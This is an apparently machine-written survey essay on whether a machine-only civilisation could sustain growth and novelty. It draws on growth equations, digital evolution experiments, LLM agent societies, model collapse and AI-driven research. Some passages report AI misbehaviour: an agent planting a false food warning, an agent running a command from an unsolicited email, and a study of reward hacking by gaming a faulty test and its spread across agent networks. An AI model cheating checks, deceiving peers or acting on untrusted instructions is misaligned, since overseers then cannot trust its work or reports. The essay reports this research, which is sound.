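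The objection has some force. Binder treats the United States as a closed economy, which assumes that it could make everything it now imports, including the Dutch machines that print its chips. Delays matter too. If equipment would grow at rate r without delays, but takes L years to start work, its actual growth rate g satisfies

g = r e^(−gL).

With r at 0.8, a two-year delay reduces growth to 0.38 a year. Doubling the equipment's productivity raises growth only to 0.54. A few slow but indispensable plants could therefore limit the growth of a civilisation whose other machines are excellent.

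*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that regulation would slow growth but probably not stop it, because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere and any country that allowed one would become much richer. This argument is about human politics, so it would not apply to a civilisation without people.

Raw materials seem a weaker objection, at least for the first few doublings. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, and Binder calculates that poorer metal ores would reduce growth by about 0.02 a year. Oil would run short by the time the economy had roughly quadrupled, but with solar or nuclear power instead, the growth rate would be 0.45 to 0.50. Copper would become a problem when the economy was around ten times its present size, because the remaining ores would be so poor that the cost estimates probably would not apply, though aluminium could replace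 copper in most electrical equipment. Even so, these estimates don't support annual doubling for long, since 13 doublings would raise humanity's energy use to roughly all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

A few tasks that machines cannot do might hold back the rest. The economists Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". They calculate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it until production was 20 times as large. But a civilisation of machines alone would have no such workers, so a single essential task that no machine can do would eventually stop everything.

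The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the calculations assume full automation, and so assume that the problem of closure is already solved.

### When upkeep stops growth

Binder's equation also assumes that an industry's output and upkeep both grow in proportion to its size. If 100 machines need ten replacements a year, a million need 100,000. Upkeep then takes the same share of output at any size, so it can never stop growth that has already started. But if upkeep rises faster than output, growth stops when upkeep takes all of the output. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter has argued that human societies run into a limit of this kind.

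In an example with invented numbers, each factory produces 100 units of goods a year and uses 20 for repairs. It also uses one unit on coordination for every 100 factories in the system. With 1,000 factories, coordination takes 10 units from each and leaves 70 for growth. With 4,000, it takes 40 and leaves 40. With 8,000, it takes 80 and growth stops. Doubling each factory's output to 200 units would raise the limit to 18,000 factories.

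In this example, the total resources needed for coordination grow with the square of the number of factories. The table varies how fast they grow but keeps the amount needed at 1,000 factories the same.

| Total coordination cost grows as | Growth stops at |
|---|---|
| N² | 8,000 factories |
| N^1.5 | 64,000 factories |
| N^1.1 | about a trillion factories |
| N | never |

The exponent therefore matters far more than the amount of upkeep needed at any one size. With an exponent of 1.1, a civilisation would probably run out of energy or materials long before upkeep stopped its growth.

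Repair work alone probably grows with an exponent close to 1, because twice as many pumps means about twice as many breakdowns. Coordination could grow much faster, with an exponent of 2 if every factory had to deal with every other. But if one coordinator could handle ten factories, another could handle ten coordinators, and so on, there would be about one coordinator for every nine factories at any size. This hierarchy works only if summaries give the upper levels enough information, which is less likely in an intricate system.

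It is hard to tell from present data which case applies to machines. Binder's third part removes most management and administrative services from the economy, on the grounds that they exist to coordinate human workers. Artificial minds would not need payrolls or offices, but they would still have to agree on plans, check one another's work and trace faults. The calculation makes no separate allowance for this work.

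Fast growth may also make the industry harder to maintain later. When an economy doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years is a negligible part of the economy for most of its life, so Binder expects builders to prefer cheap equipment that wears out sooner. Once growth slowed, the civilisation would have to replace a huge stock of short-lived machines, much of it with more durable ones.

To find the limit, researchers would have to run similar automated industries at several sizes and record what share of their labour, materials and computing went into repair and coordination. They would also have to measure output, because specialisation might make output grow faster than size and offset the extra upkeep. The larger industries would need more kinds of parts and roles as well as more machines.

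## Experiments with evolving computer programs

To become more complex, a civilisation needs a steady supply of new designs as well as industrial growth. The most direct evidence on whether an artificial world can keep supplying them comes from digital evolution experiments, in which small programs copy themselves inside a computer and sometimes make mistakes. *Ontology for the Avida digital evolution platform* describes how the resulting variants compete for memory and processor time, so that the programs best at getting and using these resources leave the most descendants.

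Von Neumann's theory showed that machines can have descendants more complex than themselves, but only an experiment can show whether a population of machines will produce such descendants. With evolving computer programs, researchers can record every ancestor, run the same world many times and change one condition at a time. They are looking for open-ended evolution, a process that keeps producing new and more complex forms, although *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes that researchers do not fully agree on how to define it.

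### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, one of the first such worlds, around 1990. A random change to ordinary machine code almost always breaks it, so Ray designed a language with only 32 instructions, whose programs were less likely to break. As Ray explains in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, each run started with a single program of 80 instructions in a memory that held about 60,000. Programs took turns on the processor. Once the memory was 80 per cent full, the system began deleting programs, mostly those that were old or made many errors.

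The first program could only copy itself. Within a few million steps, parasites of 45 instructions appeared, which had lost their copying code and ran the code of neighbouring programs instead. Hosts of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to them, and parasites of 51 instructions evolved that could overcome it. Other programs captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites to extinction. The successors of these programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats of 27 instructions later exploited the groups. All of this evolved over about a billion steps without Ray planning it.

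Novelty then became harder to find. When Ray favoured small programs, the programs in each run shrank to a minimum size and got no smaller, however long the run continued. This minimum was 22 instructions in the best run and 27 or 30 in others. When size gave no advantage, programs stayed near 80 instructions for up to 1.44 billion steps, then jumped to between 400 and 800, and were still in that range when Ray reported the results. A run of 526 million steps produced 366 different sizes of program, while one nearly five times as long produced only about three times as many.

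Size is a poor guide to complexity. At the end of a run of 15 billion steps, Ray found a program of 36 instructions that was less than half as long as its ancestor but used a more intricate copying method. It copied three instructions on each pass through its central loop, where the ancestor copied one. Human programmers use the same technique to save time.

### Stepping stones in Avida

In Avida, a later system, programs can earn extra processor time by performing logic operations. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how a complex ability evolves. The hardest task, EQU, was to compare two 32-bit strings and output a 1 wherever their bits matched. The only logic instruction available was NAND, and EQU needs at least five NANDs, correctly combined with many other instructions.

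Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could reproduce but could not perform any logic functions, and evolved for about 16,000 generations. Programs received more energy for performing harder functions. The easiest of the nine doubled a program's energy supply, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
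|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No particular simpler function was essential, but EQU did not evolve when none of them was rewarded. The populations in the last row tried about 20 million variants each, more than those in the first row, but this was a tiny fraction of the possible programs. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write had 19 instructions. With 26 instructions to choose from, a random sequence of that length would match it about once in 8 × 10^26 attempts. Many other programs also perform EQU, but evidently too few for blind search to find one.

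In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, it depended on an earlier harmful mutation. In one of these, the mutation more than halved a program's rate of reproduction, and only two individuals ever carried it. The next mutation in that line produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful one, EQU disappeared. A civilisation that discarded every design worse than its present one could miss such inventions.

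Complexity can build up in Avida, but it can also stop increasing. In the population that Lenski and colleagues followed most closely, the winning program eventually performed all nine functions that the researchers rewarded. After that, its descendants could gain an advantage only by reproducing more efficiently.

### Loops that shrank

Hiroki Sayama's evoloops, published in 1999, are loops of cells on a square grid, where each cell is in one of nine states and all cells follow the same deterministic rule. Each loop carries circulating instructions for growing an arm, which bends round and closes into a new loop. When loops collide, their instructions can change, and some of the altered loops reproduce.

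Smaller loops copy themselves faster and need less space, so ever smaller loops took over until they could hardly shrink any further. Programs in Tierra had shrunk in the same way. If artificial minds competed only on how fast they could copy themselves, selection might make them simpler too.

Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, describe a later study that examined the instructions of every loop. It found far more variety than anyone had noticed, and the loops kept evolving long after they stopped shrinking. But Sayama and Nehaniv report that in nearly all worlds of this kind, one or a few species eventually dominate.

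### Measuring whether novelty continues

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard devised a way to compare such worlds with one another and with life on Earth. The idea is that a useful innovation lasts. Each kind of organism i gets a counter, a_i, which rises by one for every time step the kind survives and drops to zero when it dies out. The total activity is the sum of the counters, which equals the number of kinds, D, times their mean activity:

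A = Σ a_i = D × Ā.

If three kinds have lasted 5, 3 and 1 steps, the total is 9 and the mean is 3. Another statistic, new activity, covers only kinds that have recently reached an age that suggests they are useful. To find that age, researchers run a "shadow" of the artificial world with the same births, deaths and mutation rate, but choose at random which individuals reproduce and which die.

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, sorted evolving systems into three classes.

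| Class | Number of kinds | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no adaptation | Bounded | Zero | Zero | The random shadows |
| 2, bounded adaptation | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo, at some settings |
| 3, unbounded adaptation | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo, an artificial world whose agents fight, trade and mate, never reached class 3, whatever its mutation rate, taxes or frequency of encounters. In *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (1997), Bedau, Snyder and colleagues had found no lasting growth in two simpler worlds, Evita and Bugs. In the fossil record, by contrast, total activity rose faster than linearly after the Cambrian explosion over 500 million years ago, both for 7,111 families of all kinds and for a separate list of 3,358 marine animal families.

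These statistics measure persistence and variety, which are closer to the number of roles in a society than to the complexity of any one member. The fossil trend is also partly an illusion, because recent rocks contain more fossils. Bedau and colleagues suggest that life on Earth may not have reached its ceiling yet, since the fossil curve looks like the early part of a Bugs run, before the run levelled off.

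Geb, an artificial world, passed the test in 2001. It contains up to 400 organisms, each with a small neural network that grows according to its genes, and they follow, fight and flee from one another. In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon reported unbounded activity but immediately questioned the result. The number of kinds in Geb is limited, so mean activity can grow forever if a single gene survives forever. Geb still passed when Channon later reset the shadow to match the real population at regular intervals and used the median instead of the mean.

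In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Standish moved a simple mathematical model of an ecology from one class to another by changing only its mutation rate, though not into the class that contains the biosphere.

### Why the plateaus occur

Most artificial worlds still plateau in complexity, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025). Researchers have attributed this to a shortage of computing power, worlds that are too simple, fixed building blocks and environments that never change.

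The clearest test of whether computing power limits complexity is Channon's *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019). Channon varied the width of Geb's square world from 10 to 80 and the maximum number of neurons per organism from 20 to 160, with 20 runs at each combination. He measured complexity as the number of different genes an organism used to build its neural network. Enlarging only the world or only the neuron limit raised complexity up to a ceiling, but no ceiling appeared when both grew together. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites this as evidence that computing power is at least part of the problem.

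But complexity grew only with the logarithm of the resources. Doubling both the world's width and the neuron limit lets the world hold eight times as many neurons, and each such step added about the same number of genes. If a civilisation followed this rule and its power use grew in line with its neurons, going from all the sunlight that reaches the Earth to the Sun's whole output would allow only about ten such steps. Nothing suggests that artificial minds would follow a rule found in Geb, but the rule shows that unlimited growth can be too slow to matter. Channon thinks that matching the complexity of nature will almost certainly require faster growth.

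Bedau and colleagues doubted that size was the main problem. They report that giving Evita and Bugs more resources made little difference. Both worlds are very simple, which leaves little room for invention. Programs in Evita interact only by competing for space, so the only possible improvement is faster copying. Agents in Bugs live on three-by-three patches of food, so no route can visit more than nine squares. But Bedau and colleagues also doubted that making the worlds more complicated would be enough. They think the main thing missing is interaction between different organisms, which in nature keeps creating new niches, or ways of making a living. For example, a tree gives a beetle somewhere to live, and the beetle provides food for a bird.

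An experiment in Avida supports this argument. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014) found that programs evolved much more complex functions when they had parasites to escape. The logic tasks were the same with or without parasites, so the parasites caused the difference. The experiment does not prove that such an arms race can continue indefinitely, because Avida has a finite list of tasks.

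Fixed building blocks are a problem if organisms can never combine into something larger, as single cells once combined into animals. Sayama tested this idea with Hash Chemistry, a toy world in which a formula gives an arbitrary fitness score to any group of elements, whatever its size. Larger groups gradually evolved, and the number of different groups that had ever reproduced kept rising almost linearly. *Hash Chemistry* (2026) continues research on the model. Combination can therefore keep producing novelty, but because the scores are arbitrary, larger groups do nothing more sophisticated than small ones.

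The evidence on changing environments is mixed. Sayama and Nehaniv describe simple grids whose rules change along with their contents. These grids produced novelty for longer than grids with fixed rules, but they contained no self-reproducing organisms. In worlds with such organisms, changing conditions can delay dominance by a few species, but perhaps not forever.

These explanations overlap, because rivals and parasites are themselves a changing environment, and a larger world has room for more of them. The experiments in Geb and Avida provide the strongest evidence, and together they suggest that extra computing power helps most when organisms create new problems for one another. No one has yet varied all four factors in the same world.

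### Bacteria in a flask

Real organisms can keep improving for a long time even in a simple environment. In 1988 Richard Lenski, who later led the Avida study, started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Every day, researchers move a sample of each population into a fresh flask with a little glucose. They regularly freeze samples so they can thaw an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants. After 50,000 generations, the descendants grew about 70 per cent faster than the ancestor, and their fitness was still rising. A curve that rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit fitted the data better than one that levels off.

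Fitness here means only how fast one strain grows compared with another in that flask, so it can rise while an organism gets simpler. All twelve populations lost the ability to live on ribose, a sugar missing from their flasks, while their fitness increased. Tierra's shortest programs likewise had about a quarter of their ancestor's code and reproduced in 146 processor steps instead of 839. A civilisation could also become steadily more efficient without gaining any new abilities.

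The bacteria did produce some novelty. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, which had been in the flasks all along but which *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. In some flasks, different types of bacteria came to live side by side. According to the experiment's website, The LTEE, the bacteria proved expectations wrong by finding new ways of living in such simple surroundings. But one major new food source in twelve populations over tens of thousands of generations is a very slow rate of invention.

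### Searches guided by language models

Newer experiments often build in less at the start or search more widely. In 2024 researchers at Google and elsewhere filled a memory with random strings of code, let pairs of strings run together and change each other, and found that self-copying programs often appeared without a designed ancestor. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) extends this work to programs that evolve other functions along with the ability to copy themselves. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* uses an automated system to look for worlds with unusual ecosystems, and *Evolving Many Worlds* (2026) trains a population of worlds to search for good environments as well as good organisms.

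Language models can replace random mutations with deliberate changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to suggest improvements, scores the results automatically and builds on the best. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. A language model could also write a program that performs EQU directly, without rewards for simpler functions along the way.

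Artificial minds therefore depend less on partial successes than the programs in Avida did, because they can use existing knowledge to skip steps that blind evolution has to take. At the edge of what they know, they probably have to rely on partial successes more. A fixed goal also remains a limit. AlphaEvolve needs someone to supply a problem and a way to score the answers, much as Lenski and colleagues supplied nine logic functions. OMNI tries to get round this limit by using a language model to choose interesting new tasks to learn, but the model's criteria for what is interesting come from human writing.

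Another approach is to make beating other evolved programs the goal. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar and colleagues had a language model write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a shared memory. Each new program had to beat all its predecessors. Over many rounds, the programs performed better against human-written programs they had not faced before, but programs from separate runs also came to behave more alike.

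## Experiments with societies of AI agents, and the record of AI research

The programs in Tierra and Avida gained new abilities only through mutation and selection. A language model is trained on much of what people have written about farming, law, engineering and trade, and it can exchange messages with other models. Researchers have therefore begun to put groups of language models into shared worlds as agents, which repeatedly observe their surroundings, choose an action and receive the result. These groups are the closest thing to an artificial civilisation so far observed.

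Early experiments with societies of AI agents were simple. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a virtual village whose agents organised a Valentine's Day party, and a simulation whose agents started as rivals and gradually arrived at a social contract. Three other experiments were more ambitious. *Project Sid* (2024), from the company Altera, put up to 500 agents into a video game. *TerraLingua* (2026) gave its agents short lives and let them leave written notes for their successors. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents internet access and a budget to live on.

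| Experiment | Agents | Length of a run | What the researchers measured | Whether it levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Project Sid* | 25 to 500 | 20 minutes to 4 hours | Number of different items collected | Yes, at about a third of the possible total |
| *TerraLingua* | 20 at the start | Up to 3,000 steps | Novelty and complexity of notes, and how far they built on earlier ones | Complexity kept growing or settled at a high level if agents could reuse notes |
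| *OpenLife* | 6 | About 12 weeks | How much the agents differed from one another | Yes, after about seven weeks |

### A village in Minecraft

Altera's agents lived in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and make them into tools. A player who wants diamonds needs an iron pickaxe, which requires a furnace, coal and a stone pickaxe, so the number of different items collected is a rough measure of technical progress. In one test, 49 agents explored for four hours. They found diamonds within about 30 minutes, but the number of different items they had collected between them stopped growing at about 320 of the game's roughly 1,000. Repeated runs ended at about the same number.

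The game still had plenty left to find, so the agents themselves set the limit. They could not see and were poor at navigating and building. Of the language models Altera tried, only the newest, GPT-4o, got this far, and a model from 2026 would probably get further.

In another experiment, 30 agents with identical personalities and the same goal became farmers, miners, guards and blacksmiths within 20 minutes. When Altera removed the software that let them keep track of one another's intentions, they chose similar roles and did not stick to them. In another village, 25 agents paid about 20 per cent of their possessions in tax, as the law required. After three campaigners turned them against the tax, a vote cut the rate to between 5 and 10 per cent, and they paid 9 per cent.

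In the 500-agent run, one town talked a lot about the environment while another took up pranks. Twenty priests preached Pastafarianism, a joke religion, and were still gaining converts after two hours. Altera also tried running more than 1,000 agents, but this overloaded the game server and some agents stopped responding.

These villages became more complex as measured by their roles and links, but the agents did not invent the roles. Their underlying models had already learned from human writing what a blacksmith does. *Project Sid* acknowledges that agents built on such models cannot show how democracy or money would arise from nothing.

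### Notes that outlived their writers

*TerraLingua* places agents on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, some of which contain food. An agent lives for at most 100 steps, dies sooner if it runs out of energy, and can spend energy to reproduce. It sees only nearby squares and carries a short memory from one step to the next. It can leave notes, which other agents can read, edit, carry off or destroy. In the main version, populations lasted 1,671 steps on average, more than 16 full lifetimes, so knowledge could survive only if agents passed it on.

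The agents wrote food maps, rules for sharing energy and survival guides that merged earlier ones. One agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south, to keep others away. Late in one run, some notes contained orders for everyone to report to a "command hub", and other agents answered with a series of freedom manifestos.

To measure novelty, the researchers had a Claude model compare each new note with all earlier ones in the same run and score it from 0 to 5. The note "Hello, I'm alive!", written at the very start, scored 5. Most notes scored 0, and in the main version about one in 500 scored above 4.2.

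A second Claude model judged which earlier notes each new note drew on. The longest chains of influence averaged 175 notes in the main version and 51 in a version where agents could write notes but never read them. Agents in the second version could still spread ideas through messages, but some of the links in its chains may be the judge's mistakes. The gap between the two averages is better evidence of accumulated knowledge than either average alone.

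Complexity is harder to interpret. The researchers combined four properties of a note's text: rare words, resistance to compression, how poorly a small language model predicted it, and nested grammar. Random gibberish would score high on the first three, and description length has the same weakness. Notes were also limited to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), so no single note could keep growing more complex for ever.

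The populations were fragile. Agents told to be creative each wrote almost twice as many notes as agents in the main version, but they neglected food and offspring and died out after about 108 steps on average. Agents with a longer memory lasted 755 steps, and those with both a longer memory and plentiful food lasted only 419. Each average comes from just five runs, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a society of language models clearly does not sustain itself automatically, even in a very simple world.

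### Six agents with a budget

The agents in *OpenLife* operated on the real internet. They could send messages, run code, publish websites and take payments. Each call to a language model used up part of an agent's budget, and an agent that spent its whole budget counted as dead.

Over about twelve weeks, one agent wrote a blog, a small game and a book of essays, and another composed more than a thousand pieces of music. A third ran a command using an access key from an unsolicited email without checking who had sent the email. After incidents like this, the agents began to record how much they trusted each contact. They also built a system for vouching for one another's identity, and a procedure under which a copy of an agent could move elsewhere only after they agreed that its host computer had failed.

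None of the agents earned enough to survive on its initial $600, so the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85 a stranger bought the book of essays for $5.

Masumori and colleagues measured how easily one could tell the agents apart by what they produced on their own. They did not measure novelty. The differences between agents grew from almost nothing in early April to a peak in mid-May, then settled somewhat lower. In conversation with each other, the agents stayed nearly indistinguishable. They became much more active without prompting, but only after the researchers deleted an instruction against having independent goals and told them they were artificial life.

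None of these three societies came close to closure. People built and repaired the computers, paid for the electricity and trained the models. In *OpenLife*, people also opened accounts, fixed faults and made software changes that the agents had requested. The experiments therefore show how agents behave when people provide their hardware and initial training.

### When more agents help

Adding agents to a team often fails to improve its work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a paper on agent teams that write software, lists the usual explanations: agents repeat one another's work, think too much alike and spend more and more effort on coordination.

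*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, all with the same computing budget. In a financial analysis that agents could divide into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than one agent. In a planning game where every step depended on the one before, a team of independent agents did 70 per cent worse than one agent. Errors multiplied 17-fold when agents worked independently, but only about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work.

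Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where that agent succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. *PACE* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this threshold. A success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a team has less room to improve on an agent that usually succeeds. The easy and hard tasks also came from different benchmarks, which may differ in ways other than difficulty.

Teams and single agents were given the same total computing, so each member of a team of five had less computing to reason with than an agent working alone. A civilisation that built new hardware for every new mind would avoid this loss, but it would still have to coordinate the extra members.

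More hardware does not help if the minds all think alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a formula from survey statistics to calculate how many independent opinions a team really has. If N agents give answers with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are worth 1.8 and thirty are worth 1.9. No number of agents can be worth more than two.

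On hard arithmetic problems, thirty copies of a small model that each checked their own work separately gave answers about as varied as those of six independent agents. After the copies debated with each other, their answers were only as varied as those of 1.8 agents. On a multiple-choice test, the figure was barely above one. Debate improved their answers, but mainly because each agent got a second look at the question. Showing them answers to unrelated questions often worked about as well. Only teams that mixed different models overcame this limit on variety. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so stronger ones might debate more productively.

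Agreement does no harm when everyone is right. But a society that runs many copies of one AI gains few new ideas from them, just as Bennett's flask of broth gains little complexity from its billionth bacterium.

Some reports of a best team size are less convincing. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that accuracy in abstract algebra rose from 60.78 per cent with two agents to 72.55 with four, then fell to 64.71 with eight, and attributes the drop to coordination overhead. These percentages match 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. If the test had only 51 questions, chance could easily explain the drop.

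Long, loosely defined tasks are harder still. On the hardest level of the test in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), a human player scored 22.1 per cent in the first 455 of 10,000 steps, already more than any of the agents. The agents often helped one another in small ways but did not coordinate for long.

These studies mostly used teams of between a few and a few dozen agents, so they cannot show whether coordination in a society of millions would take up a steady or a growing share of its resources. That difference determines whether upkeep eventually stops the society's growth.

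### How cheating spreads

A connected society can pass on bad habits as well as knowledge. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat by exploiting a flaw in an automatic check. Each agent had to write a program to pass a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. An agent could be honest and submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to satisfy the wrong test, which the instructions forbade.

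Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone, but 94 per cent did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, about a third of the agents who saw them in the team's records still went on to cheat. One likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows how to pass the faulty test, which no honest solution can pass.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours but was not told whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 others were always honest. In the first round after the cheat appeared, 11 per cent of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 per cent did. The rate was 44 per cent among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached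 only 12 per cent.

The habit did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agent cheated. In a separate experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. A society of machines could therefore clear out some bad habits by restarting its members, but they would lose whatever else they had learned and not written down.

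Models also responded very differently to seeing a cheat accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where this happened, while every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more. All the agents in the networks were copies of a single OpenAI model. A mix of models might limit the spread of a bad habit better, just as it produces more varied answers. Cutting agents off from one another's work would also stop the spread, but they could then no longer build on that work the way the agents in *TerraLingua* did with their notes.

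### Model collapse

The agents in all these experiments kept the same underlying models throughout. A lasting society would have to train new ones, and if it trained them only on the old models' output, it could lose knowledge with every generation, a process researchers call model collapse.

Suppose that one text in an archive of 100 describes a rare pump failure. A model that learns the archive's proportions perfectly will mention the failure in 1 per cent of the texts it writes. If it then writes 100 texts to train its successor, the chance that none of them mentions the failure is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. In that case, neither the successor nor any later model will mention it. The chance that the failure has disappeared is 53 per cent after two generations and more than 80 per cent after ten. This happens even without any bias against the failure, because its share drifts at random and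 cannot recover from zero. Real models usually lose rare cases faster, because they produce their most likely outputs disproportionately often.

The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), by Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

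Their experiment replaced nearly all the data in each generation, whereas a well-run archive would keep it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. For a simple statistical model, they proved that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, while accumulating it keeps the error below π²/6 (about 1.6) times its initial value. Each new batch is a smaller part of the total, so the nth generation adds only 1/n² as much error as the first, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6. Accumulating data also prevented collapse in experiments with language models and image models. In the pump example, the failure can't disappear as long as the original 100 texts stay in the archive.

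A model can avoid collapse and still stop improving. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues showed that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Some of the same researchers found in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) that checking synthetic data and discarding the bad examples can prevent this, even if the checker is imperfect.

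### What could take the place of human data

A society of machines could easily keep a copy of everything people have written, so model collapse is avoidable and probably doesn't limit the society's complexity. The society would still need a source of new knowledge, and a sealed deterministic society can add almost nothing to its description length.

Experiments and everyday contact with the world, such as a telescope observation, a failed pump or a stranger buying a book, can provide information that no model could have generated on its own. Collecting this information takes time, though. Even a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human may have to wait years to learn how long a new bearing design lasts, because faster thinking doesn't make the bearing wear out sooner.

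A proof checker adds no outside facts, but it reliably separates valid proofs from invalid ones, so a society of AI agents can train on its own successes without passing on its mistakes. Games have the same advantage. Zhang and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself and found strategies that no human had used. The rules of Go determined who won, so the program did not depend on its own estimate of how well it had played. Methods like this can add to logical depth and functional information with no new data, but only where a reliable check exists.

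### AI doing research

AI systems already contribute a good deal to research, including research on AI, but how much they speed it up is hard to measure. In a review published in May, the evaluation group METR (2026) examined a risk report from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on the use of its models, which METR considered too small and too coarse. METR also noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately, and thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

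Even if AI doubled the speed of research, another doubling might not follow. New ideas have become harder to find for human researchers, and another doubling depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than this difficulty grows.

Faster coding does not speed up research by the same factor, a point readers discussed under a post by Thomas Kwa of METR about the rise in Anthropic's code output. As in Amdahl's law, if coding took half of researchers' time, even instant coding could at most double their output. One reader reported that AI let their team test more product ideas for less money, but they found good ideas about as often as before.

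The evidence from mathematics is clearer. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Each solution cost no more than about $2,000. People and the model then prepared the papers together, according to the announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

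OpenAI's proofs about the exponential time hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture followed in October. Human mathematicians built up the supply of good open problems over many decades, and Willison quotes a warning that people are now mining it "in a non-renewable fashion". Such problems could therefore become scarce. To keep making discoveries, a society of machines would have to come up with good questions as well as answers.

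### Checkable and open-ended work

Mathematics suits AI partly because a computer can check the results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project collects problems that were unsolved when it set them and whose answers a program can check. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding such a grid is extremely hard, but a laptop can check one in moments by making 222,778 comparisons between rows.

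A self-sustaining civilisation would have some work that is easy to check and some that is open-ended. It could test a new chip design or a repaired pump fairly quickly. It would find out much more slowly whether it had divided its labour well, kept the right records or chosen the right research for the next century, and by then it might be too late to change course. Better simulations could make some of these questions checkable, but somebody would first have to notice that the question needed asking. Masumori and colleagues found their agents weakest at this. The language models competently solved problems people gave them but were much worse at working out for themselves which problems they had to solve to stay alive.

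## What the history of human societies suggests

Human societies have tried to sustain themselves for thousands of years, and some grew very complex and then collapsed. Some of the limits they met arose because people learn slowly, live short lives and need a lot of effort to communicate, so those limits may not apply to machines.

### Tainter's diminishing returns

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter (1988) argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. A state builds granaries and appoints officials to run them to guard against famine, and it raises an army and more taxes to pay for it to guard against invasion. Each addition then takes resources to maintain every year. People generally start with the solutions that need the fewest resources and are most widely useful, so later ones need more resources and achieve less.

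Suppose every hundred officials in a kingdom eat 100 tonnes of grain a year. The first hundred save 1,000 tonnes a year from rot and theft, the second hundred save another 300, and the third hundred save only 60 more. The third hundred leave the kingdom 40 tonnes a year worse off, even though the officials as a whole still save far more than they eat.

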